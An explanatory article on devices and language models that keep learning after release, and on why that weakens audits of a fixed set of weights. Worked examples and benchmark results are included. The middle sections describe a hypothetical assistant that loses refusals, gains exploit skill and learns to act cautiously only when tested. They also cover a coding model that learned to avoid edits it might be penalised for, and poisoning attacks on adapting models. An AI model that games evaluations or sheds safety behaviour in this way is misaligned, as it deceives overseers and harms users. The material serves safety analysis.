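# Devices that keep learning after release, and the loss of a fixed audited model

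## What it means to audit a fixed model, and how devices change it

On-device learning means changing a released neural network's weights on the device that uses it. Weights are the stored numbers that determine how a network turns inputs into outputs, such as a sound into a recognised word or a vibration into a fault warning. Some microcontrollers, phones and specialised chips already support this, and researchers are attempting something similar with large language models.

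Learning after release matters for safety because most of what anyone can establish about a network beforehand, including test scores, certificates and maps of its internals, applies to one particular set of weights. Once a device has changed some of those weights, it may or may not still behave as the testers found, and nobody can tell which from the old test report alone.

### From training to release

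A network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a weight that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 news article from Transformer, explains that the weights start out random. Training then adjusts them step by step until inputs produce useful outputs. Running the trained network on new inputs, which is called inference, uses the weights without changing them, so the network stays the same however many questions it answers.

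The developer usually trains the network on a large computer, then freezes the weights. Evaluators test the frozen model on data not used in training. Depending on the product, they may also probe it for dangerous behaviour, study its internals or put it through certification. The maker then copies the same weights onto every unit it sells. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 70 works on learning in very small devices, describes this split between training and inference as the historically dominant approach in its field. Under this approach, developers measure performance once, after training ends.

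The audited model is the exact set of weights that went through this process. Because the weights stay fixed, anyone with access to a unit can check that it holds the right ones by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any byte of the file changes. If a unit misbehaves three years later, an investigator can load the same weights in a laboratory and, given the same inputs, look for the same error. Fixed weights mean that people use the same model that was tested, but they don't guarantee a good audit. Tests cover a tiny share of possible inputs, and real-world conditions can drift away from those in the test data.

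Pavan and colleagues point out that, with on-device learning, the model a device will run does not yet exist when its developers evaluate it. Researchers therefore evaluate the learning procedure, usually off the device, by feeding it a stream of real data that they held back to simulate use after release. A good result shows that the procedure handled that stream, but it is weaker evidence about the weights that any particular owner's device will end up with.

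### One correction on a wristband

An invented product makes the change concrete. A wristband logs whether its owner is walking or cycling. The early part of its network turns a few seconds of motion data into two numbers, x₁ for arm swing and x₂ for vibration. The output layer has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and computes a score and then a probability that the owner is walking:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

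p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The wristband logs a walk if p is above 0.5. The factory weights are w = (2.00, −1.00), so arm swing counts towards walking and vibration counts against it.

The owner goes out with a pushchair. One hand grips a rattling handle, which gives x = (0.5, 1.5). The score is 2.00 × 0.5 − 1.00 × 1.5 = −0.5, the probability is 0.38, and the wristband logs a bicycle ride. The owner corrects the entry to "walking", which supplies a label y = 1. The device now takes one gradient step, meaning that it shifts each weight in the direction that most quickly reduces the error on this example. For a layer of this kind, with the standard logarithmic measure of error, the rule is

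new w = w − η(p − y)x

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With η = 0.5 the weights move from (2.00, −1.00) to (2.16, −0.53). The pushchair walk now scores 0.28, for a probability of 0.57, and the wristband gets it right. The same two weights also decide every other case:

| Activity (arm swing, vibration) | Probability of walking, factory weights | Probability of walking, after one step |
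|---|---|---|
| Walking with a pushchair (0.5, 1.5) | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary walk (1.0, 0.2) | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Cycling on a smooth road (0.1, 1.0) | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Cycling on gravel (0.3, 1.0) | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The model now classifies the gravel ride as a walk, although the audited model classified it correctly. The owner said nothing about gravel, but the two activities share weights, so changing the weights for one changed them for the other. Accuracy is three out of four both before and after the step, so a tester who compared only the totals would see no change.

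This toy example uses a large learning rate, and a step half the size would have changed none of the four classifications. But the update mechanism is the ordinary one, and a device may take many such steps. The growing difference between the running model and the audited one, in weights or in behaviour, is called drift. Drift also differs between owners, so a thousand wristbands that left the factory with one audited model can be running a thousand different models by the summer. For example, someone who cycles on gravel every day and owns no pushchair will change the same factory weights in a different way.

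### Why only the last part usually learns

In the wristband, only the output layer changed. The feature extractor, which turns raw motion into two numbers, stayed as it was when it left the factory. Pavan and colleagues found that this design, a frozen, pre-trained extractor followed by a small trainable part, is dominant on real small devices, both in systems that learn once and in systems that keep learning. These systems also have a buffer that collects new examples, a condition that triggers learning, and a procedure that updates the weights.

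Texas Instruments' *On-Device Training (ODT)*, the documentation for a microcontroller toolkit, compares on-device training with the traditional flow. In the traditional flow, the developer trains the model on a PC, compiles it and deploys it for inference only. In the new flow, the developer splits the trained model, compiles the early layers for inference and ships the last layers with a training library. One line in a settings file sets how many of the last layers can learn (three in the sample). The worked examples include one that detects abnormal fan blades and one that recognises arc faults, a kind of electrical fault, using a model with about 24,000 weights.

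The split is mostly a way to save memory and time. Pavan and colleagues attribute it to hardware limits, since training a whole network takes far more of both than training its last layers. It also helps auditors, though only as a by-product, because the frozen part still matches its original hash and what testers learned about the features it extracts still applies. What they learned about the final classification may no longer apply, because it depends on the part that changed.

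The split is also not universal. The Texas Instruments toolkit allows full training as well in its floating-point version, and most of the sensor-correction systems in the survey have no learned extractor because their inputs are already only a few numbers.

Devices also differ in when they learn. Some collect a batch of examples, train once and then only run inference. The model is then fixed again, and an inspector could in principle test it like any other, but it is no longer the model the maker audited. Other devices keep learning for as long as they operate, so an inspection covers only the weights at the time it is done.

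### Three ways the data can change

Makers accept these complications because conditions after release rarely match those in the laboratory. Texas Instruments gives three practical reasons: installations differ, raw sensor data may have to stay on the device for privacy, and collecting data, retraining and reinstalling the model each time is costly. Pavan and colleagues sort the field by how the data change. Here p_t(x, y) is the joint probability of a sensor reading x and its correct label y at time t, and T is the moment of deployment.

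In the single-change regime, the data shift once, at T, and p_t stays constant afterwards. A typical case is a voice device that learns a wake word its user chooses during set-up. For the wristband, the change would be a new owner whose gait differs from those in the training data but changes little over time. Researchers test such systems by letting them learn from a held-back stream and then scoring them on separate data from the same new conditions.

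Under concept drift, p_t changes repeatedly after T, and what the model learned earlier stops being useful. The term refers to a change in the data, so it can affect even a frozen model. For example, if a pressure sensor's readings shift with its environment, the model that corrects them must be updated to match. The usual test scores the model's prediction for each new reading, then uses that reading to update the model, and reports a running average of the scores. Pavan and colleagues found only one real-world application of this kind, sensor calibration, which suggests that perpetual adaptation on microcontrollers is still rare outside benchmarks.

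Continual learning has the same formal definition, since p_t again changes after T, but here the aim is for the device to learn new tasks as they arrive while keeping the old ones. One example in the survey is a headset that reads brain signals and learns new motor commands, ideally without losing those it already recognises. The wristband would need continual learning if its owner taught it rowing and still expected it to log walks.

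The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. The gravel ride is a small example. A network doesn't keep each skill in its own set of weights, so the updates that store a new skill can overwrite weights that held an old one. Researchers first observed the effect in very small networks more than 35 years ago, according to the Transformer article, and it persists in large language models. A common defence is to keep some record of earlier data and mix it into each round of training. To detect forgetting, researchers keep a test set for every stage and repeat the old tests after each new stage. Developers can do this in the laboratory, but a wristband sold without its test sets can't be checked this way.

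### Personalisation that leaves the weights alone

Many products adapt to their users without retraining the model. A news app can store a reader's favourite topics and feed them into an unchanged model as extra inputs. Harvard Edge's textbook chapter *On-Device Learning* recommends considering this approach before local training, which is more complicated. Chatbots that remember their users mostly do something similar. Li (2026) notes in *User as Engram* that most personalisation of language models keeps a user's facts outside the weights, in a memory file or a searchable index. The software looks up the relevant entries and puts them into the prompt, the text that the model processes for each request. According to the Transformer article, praising a chatbot's answer during a conversation does not change the model's weights.

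A memory file can still change behaviour a great deal, so a tester needs to examine it too. But the file is separate from the model, so an investigator can read, delete or replace it, and the device still runs the audited weights. An altered weight is much harder to interpret, because a value such as −0.53 doesn't show which of the owner's activities, such as pushing a pushchair, led to it.

When the maker updates a model, the weights change, sometimes very fast, but a complete new version exists before anyone receives it. The software company Cursor updates its coding model Composer this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions, converts users' reactions into a training signal, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests on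 the result and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. For an earlier model, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and collect the data for the next step.

Composer is better described as a rapid series of frozen models than as one model that learns in use. Each version can have its own audit, though a five-hour cycle leaves little time for a thorough one. The process has also produced unwanted behaviour. At one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because its training never penalised it for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say they caught this through monitoring and changed the training signal.

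Some research designs change the weights a model uses while leaving its stored base file unchanged. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds a small set of trainable weights on top of a frozen base model. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proposes a second network that generates adjustments to a language model's weights from the live conversation and revises them as the session proceeds. A hash of the base file would match the audited version throughout, even though the weights in use would differ from it. For such systems, the audited model has to include the added part for a match to mean much.

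### What learns after release today

Small industrial devices are the clearest examples. Besides the Texas Instruments toolkit, there are microcontrollers from the Japanese chipmaker ROHM that learn on site to detect anomalies in equipment. ROHM's *Edge Computing AI MCUs (Solist-AI™ MCUs)* describes a simple three-layer network that adapts to differences between machines and installations, and *Solist-AI algorithm and learning, AxlCORE-ODL features* (2025) says that the network needs no earlier training in the cloud. There may then be no factory-trained model to audit, only a learning procedure. The *Solist-AI* page describes status lights that blink orange during learning and shine green during monitoring, so a technician can at least see which is happening.

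Neuromorphic chips, which are built from artificial neurons and synapses that communicate by brief pulses called spikes, are also sold with this ability. BrainChip has announced production shipments of its AKD1500, which it advertises as capable of on-chip learning, meaning the chip that holds the weights can also change them. In Electronic Specifier's *BrainChip launches AKD1500 Edge AI co-processor*, a company representative says the chip can learn to recognise a new face after seeing it only a few times. These are the vendor's descriptions, and they don't show how many customers switch the learning on.

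The word "learning" in a product description is weak evidence that a device changes its weights. The real product most similar to the invented wristband is a motion sensor from Bosch. Bosch Sensortec's *Self-learning AI sensor* (2020) says that wearers can relearn and replace its built-in activities directly from the device. A sensor could do that by changing weights or by storing a template of each movement and comparing new motion against it, and an auditor would need to know which.

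Phones reach the most people. Harvard Edge calls keyboard prediction the most mature and widely deployed use of on-device learning, and its main example is Google's Gboard, which has used federated learning since 2017. In federated learning, each phone computes a weight change from its owner's typing, and a server combines many such changes into a shared model without collecting the text. If the phone keeps a personal version of the model, that version's weights drift from the audited ones, as the wristband's do. If the phone only receives the combined model, the maker can test a finished set of weights before sending it out, and the case is closer to Cursor's.

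Large language models are still frozen after release, except in some research. As of 5 December 2026, no developer of a widely used language model appears to have announced one that changes its own weights during use. Hernández-Lobato wrote in September that a conventional model cannot learn from live interaction because its weights are frozen after training. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) reports experiments in which a language model edits its own weights.

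Commercial interest is growing, though. Quartz (2026) reported in June that a startup called Engram had launched with $98 million and early partnerships with Microsoft, Notion and the legal software company Harvey. Its founders want to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, two of them say they hope everyone will have a model that is "always training". The work with Microsoft is still a pilot, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. Part of the company's technical basis is a method that trains a compact, reusable cache for a collection of documents. A model can consult this cache without changing its own weights, so a customer would have to ask which parts of the system change.

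## Arguments that an evaluation lapses when the weights change

The reasoning behind the worry about learning devices fits into three premises and a conclusion:

1. An evaluation is evidence about the weights that the evaluators tested.
2. A device that learns after release replaces some or all of those weights.
3. Evidence about one set of weights carries over to another only as far as something limits how differently the two can behave.

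So, once a device has learned, its old evaluation supports claims about it only as far as somebody has established such a limit.

This is a conclusion about evidence. The updated model may be no worse than the audited one, or even safer.

Few people would dispute the first premise. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Cell Learning* that a released language model gathers a benchmark report, a red-team review (in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour), integration tests and increasingly an outside sign-off, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. They regard the loss of that certification, rather than computing time, as the main drawback of learning after release. The second premise is true by definition here, although a wristband that retrains only its output layer changes far fewer weights than a network that retrains every layer. Most of the disagreement is about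 what could supply the limit.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) uses z_{s,t} for a system's internal state after turn t of session s, including its weights and any stored memory. The system draws its response to an input x from the distribution p(· | z_{s,t}, x). In a frozen system the state is always z_{0,0}, so a test on release day samples the same distribution that a user meets a year later. In a learning system the state changes, so users may no longer face the distribution that the test sampled. To reuse the result, an auditor needs some reason to think that p has changed little where it matters.

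A device's success at a new task is no reason to assume that its earlier evaluation still applies. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) separates adaptation, which changes a model, from "assurance renewal", which determines whether an earlier safety claim still applies to the changed system. A delivery robot that learns to cross gravel has adapted, but its success on gravel is no evidence that it still stops for pedestrians.

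*What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, warned that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static model. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, apply the same argument to neuromorphic chips. Auditors can feed a system inputs and watch its outputs, inspect its weights, or review the records of its training data and development. Kashif and colleagues argue that on-chip learning undermines all three methods, because the weights keep changing, the updates are hard to record or reproduce, and the training data include whatever the sensors pick up. They conclude that audit and certification "become obsolete". Their premises don't support so strong a conclusion, since a chip that changes only a few weights, or changes them only slightly, may keep most of its tested behaviour. They also report no measurements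 of a chip before and after learning.

### A coding assistant after six months

Fazl Barez describes an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). CodeBot's weights update when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. It then learns from its users for six months.

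During that time, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons. CodeBot learns from these discussions and becomes better at exploiting software than it was when evaluators tested it. This change, called capability drift, can happen without anyone intending it.

CodeBot may also start to refuse less often. Many of the users who push back against a refusal are honest developers who want to get on with their work. If the updates favour responses that satisfy users, CodeBot learns over thousands of conversations that people who push back usually have a good reason.

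Finally, CodeBot may learn to recognise the formal, systematic questioning of a test and behave more cautiously there than in ordinary use. Even a new evaluation would then mislead auditors. Testing more often might not help, since a model that learns from every interaction also learns from the tests.

The scenarios are thought experiments, and some are more convincing than others. The erosion of refusals has the most complete mechanism, and it has a partial parallel in Cursor's Composer, which learned to ask clarifying questions. Capability drift requires updates that store what was said in conversations, not just whether users liked the results. For CodeBot to learn to recognise tests, something would have to reward caution during them, and Barez raises this only as a possibility.

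Refusals are as vulnerable to catastrophic forgetting as any other skill, because safety training is stored in the same weights. Samuel Knoche's post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) describes a less obvious way they could be lost. A model learns to refuse certain requests as it currently understands them. If later learning changes what it counts as deception or harm, it may interpret the same request differently and not refuse it, even though no update concerned refusals.

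Barez says an evaluation of such a system has a half-life. The comparison suggests steady, predictable decay, which nobody has established, and one update could matter more than the thousand before it. The practical consequences are easier to accept. Documentation goes out of date, version numbers lose their meaning, and after an accident investigators have to separate the original training from what the system learned later. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that a monitor tuned on the released model may raise alarms about inputs the system has since learned to handle, and miss new kinds of failure.

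### Safety training no longer comes last

Developers of language models now apply safety measures before release, and nothing changes the weights afterwards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a forum analysis from June 2026, calls this the last-mover advantage. A model that learns on the job loses this advantage, because its weights keep changing as customers use it. Use becomes another phase of training, in which the objective is to do well at whatever task the customer sets and nobody has selected the data for safety.

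The last-mover argument goes further than the three premises, which imply only that the old evidence weakens. It gives a reason to expect change in a particular direction, towards whatever the work rewards. The analysis supports this by comparison with people, who can become less honest about their time when their employer rewards billable hours. The comparison is suggestive, but it is weak evidence of how a network will respond. The argument also depends on the job. A coding assistant that learns from approval has an obvious incentive to refuse less. A vibration monitor doesn't refuse requests, but it might come to treat a slowly failing bearing as normal.

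Under this argument, filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that a model never learns it would lose much of its value as a safety measure, even if the model's dispositions stayed the same. A frozen model can still read such material in a prompt, but it can work with only a limited amount at once, whereas a model that keeps learning could accumulate it. An attacker could also supply the material one item at a time, which is harder to detect than a complete training file submitted for inspection.

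The severity of this problem depends on the kind of update. Unbounded updates can move a system arbitrarily far from the version evaluators tested, while bounded updates keep it within some distance of that version. Updates are legible if a person can read them, as with notes in a text file, and opaque if nobody can readily interpret them, as with most changes to weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats both distinctions as matters of degree and rates the risks as much more severe when updates are unbounded and opaque.

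Limiting the size of an update does not limit its effects, since one line in a notes file can lead an agent to skip a safety check. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent that stores everything it learns in files could reproduce itself without access to its weights.

According to the analysis, companies are somewhat unlikely to release systems with unbounded, opaque updates to the public, but open-source versions will probably appear once the technique is widespread. If those versions proved much more capable, companies would have a reason to release such systems too.

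### The case for continued learning

A frozen model can also become unsafe because the world around it changes. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) make this case in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, which concerns systems that learn from rewards for their actions. They list four sources of change. A system's own actions alter its surroundings, as when a recommender changes what its users like. Conditions shift for outside reasons, such as the seasons or ageing hardware. People revise the goals, for example after a new regulation. Situations also arise that no finite training period included. They conclude that freezing is not a viable safer option, because a fixed system either degrades or needs people to step in, and both carry risks.

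In one paper's simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed controller fails as friction builds up, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance. The paper also cites commercial successes. Cursor's code-completion system showed 21% fewer suggestions after continued training, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders, which learns from live results, brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. These figures are good evidence that adaptation is useful, but they don't measure whether earlier safety findings still held. Cursor's gains also came from a series of frozen versions.

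Refusing updates also has drawbacks. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) argues that evaluators should count the useful updates that a strict approval process blocks, because a system with fewer observed violations is not necessarily a better learner. A frozen model also keeps its faults, while continued learning might let developers quickly correct a system that misbehaves in an unforeseen situation.

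This reply weakens the common inference that a model is safe to use because it hasn't changed since its audit. An evaluation covers a model under certain conditions, and freezing the weights preserves the model but not the conditions. But the reply doesn't show that the old evaluation still applies to a model that has learned. Behdin and colleagues themselves recommend continual validation and a fallback system in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. They also restrict their claim to settings with a trustworthy reward signal, noting that feedback on a home cleaning robot is sporadic and that a failing sensor can corrupt what a system learns.

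The remaining disagreement is about who decides when to update. Behdin and colleagues see human-scheduled retraining as a constraint because it limits when and how the system can improve. It is valuable to an auditor because it lets someone test the new weights before anyone relies on them.

### Memory and context can change behaviour too

Another objection is that the argument puts too much emphasis on weights. In *Context Scaling*, Qiu (2026) writes a model's behaviour as P_θ(d | c), the probability of a decision d given weights θ and context c, which includes the prompt, retrieved documents and stored memories. The context can change even when the weights are fixed, so accumulated context can shift what a system refuses after the model has passed its safety evaluation. Weight updates are an additional source of drift.

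Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report experimental support for this in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They gave AI agents memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or concern about cost, then set tasks where those traits should have made no difference. All eight models still chose worse settings for the software tools they operated, at rates of 0.38 to 0.83 with these memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. The team had refined its 105 scenarios as a stress test, so the rates don't indicate how often this happens in ordinary use. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly warns that agents may store a passing error and later treat it as established knowledge, but says that existing findings don't establish how common such problems are.

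It can also be hard to tell why an agent gets worse over time. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) notes that the cause may be contaminated memory, a change in the requests the agent receives, or both. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) finds risks in the memory, tools and workflow of agents that modify themselves, as well as in the retraining of the model.

Capabilities can grow without any learning. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. An evaluation with a small computing budget may understate what the same weights can do with a larger one.

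The first premise is therefore too narrow for many products. An evaluation is evidence about the weights together with the memory, tools and computing budget that the testers used. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes evaluating the whole deployed system for this reason. A matching hash of the weights is then not enough to show that the evaluation still applies. Changed weights still pose a separate problem. An operator can delete a bad memory and keep the rest, but Barez notes that nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful pattern from a network's weights. Restoring a saved copy would remove the pattern, but also everything useful that the system had learned since the copy was made.

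### How much a small update can change

The most constructive reply is to accept the argument and try to supply the missing limit on how far the weights can move. If they can move only a little, most of the old findings may still hold. This can be proved for the wristband described earlier. A change Δw in the weights alters the score for an input x by at most ‖Δw‖ × ‖x‖, where the double bars mean length. An activity therefore keeps its classification as long as ‖Δw‖ is less than |s| / ‖x‖, where |s| is its original score, ignoring the sign.

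| Activity | Factory score | Shortest weight change that could flip the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Walking with a pushchair | −0.5 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary walk | 1.8 | 1.77 |
| Cycling on a smooth road | −0.8 | 0.80 |
| Cycling on gravel | −0.4 | 0.38 |

The owner's correction moved the weights by 0.49, which was enough to change the results for both the pushchair walk and the gravel ride. Capping the change at 0.35 would have let the wristband correct the pushchair walk while guaranteeing that the other three results stayed the same. A cap of 0.30 would have kept the whole test report valid, but the wristband could not have learned the correction its owner wanted.

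The guarantee is this simple because only one layer is trainable and the table covers only four inputs. In a large network, a small change to the weights can greatly change its behaviour. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) gives an extreme example, a language model that passes standard tests of its responses but becomes misaligned after one update on harmless data. The researchers trained the model to do this, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary models are so fragile, but it does disprove the general claim that one small update is always safe.

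Liu and colleagues' method confines each weight to the interval that rounds to its original stored value, so the released file can be recovered exactly. They explicitly do not claim that the original validation transfers to the updated model. In one series of updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by 8.2 points after the first task, although every weight still rounded to its released value. A bound on weights helps an auditor only when someone has linked it to a bound on behaviour. Later sections cover methods that attempt this.

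None of these arguments shows how large drift is in practice, or how common. Abbas and colleagues define a quantity that would help, the probability that two successive versions of a system treat the same request differently:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering or refusing. For the wristband's classifications, the owner's correction gives a D of 0.5 because two of the four activities changed category, even though accuracy stayed the same. D doesn't distinguish improvements from failures, and it misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome is unchanged. More importantly, computing D requires running both versions.

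Even good measurements may not be enough to predict how a system that keeps learning will behave. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that tiny differences in experience could lead two copies to behave very differently, or that rare sequences of inputs could push a system into a lasting pattern that never appeared in trials. They regard the severity of both problems in any particular system as an open empirical question. A single pair of diverging copies would demonstrate the first problem, but no number of trials without divergence can rule it out in every case.

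## Experiments on how behaviour shifts under continued learning

The longest controlled tests of drift come from image recognition, where researchers can feed a network millions of pictures, let it update itself as it goes, and compare it with a frozen copy throughout. They study test-time adaptation, in which a trained model adjusts to the inputs it meets in use without being given the correct answers. Adaptation often helps at first, but on long streams of images many methods have ended up less accurate than the frozen copy.

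### Learning without labels

A camera in fog has nobody to tell it what its pictures show, so it needs a substitute for the right answer. Many methods use the model's own confidence. If a network gives probabilities y₁ to y_C to C possible classes, the entropy of its answer is

H = −(y₁ log y₁ + … + y_C log y_C)

Entropy is zero when the network puts all the probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly across classes. Entropy minimisation adjusts the weights after each batch of inputs to lower entropy, which makes the network more certain of whichever answer it already rated most likely. Tent, which many later methods build on, changes only a small set of scale and shift weights throughout the network.

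Minimising entropy works if the model's first predictions are mostly right, but it can reinforce mistakes when they aren't. In the wristband example described earlier, the factory weights gave a 62% probability that the pushchair walk was a bicycle ride, and the owner's correction reversed that. Had the device minimised entropy instead, one step at the same learning rate would have raised the probability to 66%. Similar mistakes then become more likely, and each one pushes the weights further in the same direction. A network with hundreds of classes can end up giving the same few answers to every input, because giving them with high confidence keeps entropy low.

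### Longer tests, worse results

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a stream long enough to expose this. Each run had 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual test. Every image carried two kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, and one slowly faded as the other grew, much as fog turns to rain. There were three levels of difficulty, with nine runs at each. The models updated after every 64 images, or roughly 117,000 times in a run. Average accuracy, in per cent, for a standard image classifier was as follows:

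| Version | Usual shorter stream | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Updates running statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA (ignores unreliable images) | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA (also keeps weights near their start) | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| Resets every 1,000 updates | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

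ETA is the most worrying case for anyone who has to approve a learning device. On the shorter stream it more than doubled the frozen model's accuracy and showed no sign of trouble, but on the longer medium stream it was almost always wrong. Press and colleagues define collapse as falling below the frozen model's accuracy, and all but one of the existing methods that trained weights collapsed. The exception, EATA, also fell below the frozen model when they switched to a different type of network, scoring 38.5% against 42.0% on the medium stream.

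The best-performing method, which was also the crudest, adapted as ETA does but reloaded the original weights every 1,000 updates. Apart from accuracy, an auditor might like the resets because they keep returning the device to the audited model, so drift can build up for at most 1,000 updates. But testing the original weights doesn't cover the model as it changes between resets.

Three years later, the problem has eased but hasn't gone away. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reran many newer methods on the same kind of stream in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*. PALM, a 2025 method, scored 1.6% on the easy version, where the frozen model scored 33.9%. The best adapting methods did well on the easy and medium versions, whether or not they used resets.

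Lim and colleagues also found that accuracy drops sharply after each full reset and takes time to recover. Their alternative measures whether the model's answers are concentrated in fewer classes than usual, which a device can do without knowing any correct answers. When the concentration exceeds its running average, it resets only the layers nearest the output, and more of them if the concentration is severe. On the hardest stream, this raised one strong method's accuracy from 12.5% to 22.2%, compared with 15.4% for periodic full resets. Unnecessary resets did little harm. In one test, lowering the threshold improved accuracy even though it caused more of them, which suggests that a device can benefit without detecting collapse precisely.

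### Keeping one copy fixed

Another popular defence uses two copies of the model. The student learns from the teacher's answers, and the teacher follows the student slowly, as a running average of its weights:

new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student

With the usual averaging coefficient β of 0.999, a single bad update barely changes the teacher. But after n updates, the original weights make up only βⁿ of the average, which is below 1% by the 5,000th update. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* that averaging therefore only delays the build-up of errors. As the student's mistakes enter the teacher's weights, the training targets it produces get worse.

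One experiment repeated a standard sequence of corrupted images 20 times. With one simple training objective, the student's accuracy averaged 27.3% over a single pass and 7.9% over all 20, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted model. With the teacher fixed at its original weights (β = 1), the student averaged 28.8% over a single pass and 31.3% over all 20. Across four published methods, five long benchmarks and two batch sizes, the ordinary versions finished at least one percentage point below the unadapted model in 21 of 40 cases, compared with three for the versions with a fixed teacher.

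A fixed teacher can also make a model less accurate. One method, CoTTA, scored 52.8% on a long sequence with its ordinary teacher and 35.4% with a fixed one. But Sójka and colleagues also counted negative flips, which are inputs that the original model classified correctly and the adapted one gets wrong. The rate of negative flips kept rising with each repetition under the ordinary teacher and stayed level under the fixed one. Auditors most need to know about these flips, which overall accuracy can hide, as it did with the wristband's gravel ride.

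### What carries over to small devices

These benchmarks test learning under easier conditions than a released device would face. *Tempora* (2026) points out that most evaluations wait for a model to finish adapting before they deliver the next batch, whereas a real camera keeps producing pictures. The benchmarks also supply plenty of data, while a sleep tracker gets one useful recording a night.

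In *BoTTA*, Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025) tested five adaptation methods under limits closer to those of a phone or a security camera. They adapted a model to a small set of images, then froze it and tested it on a larger set. With 512 images or fewer, Tent and a related method brought no improvement on the main image test. SHOT, which assigns provisional labels and trains on them, raised the score from 26.9% to 37.1% with 128 noisy images. It reached 45.3% when scored on the same 128 images, so the usual way of testing, on the adaptation images themselves, overstates its performance. More data didn't always help. On another type of network, SHOT's score fell from 80% to 72% when the adaptation set grew from 4,096 to 8,192 images.

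To fit a vision model on a microcontroller, developers normally merge its normalisation layers into neighbouring layers and round its weights to 8-bit integers. Rehan, Ali and colleagues (2026) note in *FORGE* that methods such as Tent can't run on the resulting model, because the installed software can't compute the updates. Training software can restore this ability, but it requires substantial memory and computation.

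The paper's own method does not change the weights. It tracks the mean and spread of each channel's output and rescales the output so that both match the values recorded before release. On corrupted images, this raised average accuracy by 20.9 percentage points from 50.4%. On an ESP32-S3, a cheap microcontroller, the adaptation used 8.3 millijoules, or 6.8% of the energy used to run the model. A hash of the weights would not detect this change, so an auditor would also have to check the running mean and spread.

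The collapse results apply most directly to devices that use their own predictions as training labels over a long period. They apply less to a wristband that learns from its owner's corrections, or to a device that trains once and stops. Image benchmarks cannot show whether a bearing monitor with a few thousand weights would collapse as an image classifier does.

### Poisoned inputs

Outsiders can change a model that learns from its inputs. On a shared online service, an attacker could submit inputs that make the model worse for everyone. Early studies found such attacks highly effective, but some assumed that the attacker could see the current weights or other people's inputs, or could poison the model before it began adapting.

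*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) removed those advantages by testing an attacker who knew only the original weights, saw only the answers to their own inputs and controlled only part of the stream. Adapting models held up better under these limits than earlier work had suggested, but Su and colleagues also designed a stronger attack that works within them, so the risk remains. Ignoring low-confidence inputs, averaging the weights over time and randomly restoring some original weights all seemed promising as defences. On a device with a single owner, an attacker would have to get the inputs in front of the sensor, which is hard for a wristband but easy for a camera in a station.

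Language models can also learn from unlabelled inputs. In test-time reinforcement learning, one of the approaches that *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) surveys, a model's own answers to new questions supply the training signal. For example, the model might answer each question several times and treat the majority answer as correct. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when researchers mixed harmful requests into the questions, training amplified the model's existing tendencies, making safe models safer and vulnerable ones more harmful. The same update rule can therefore strengthen or weaken a safety finding, depending on the starting model.

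### Refusals after harmless training

An audit of a language model covers more than accuracy. A model can lose accuracy, lose safety behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests, or gain an ability that evaluators didn't find before release. These changes can happen separately, so a test for one may miss the others.

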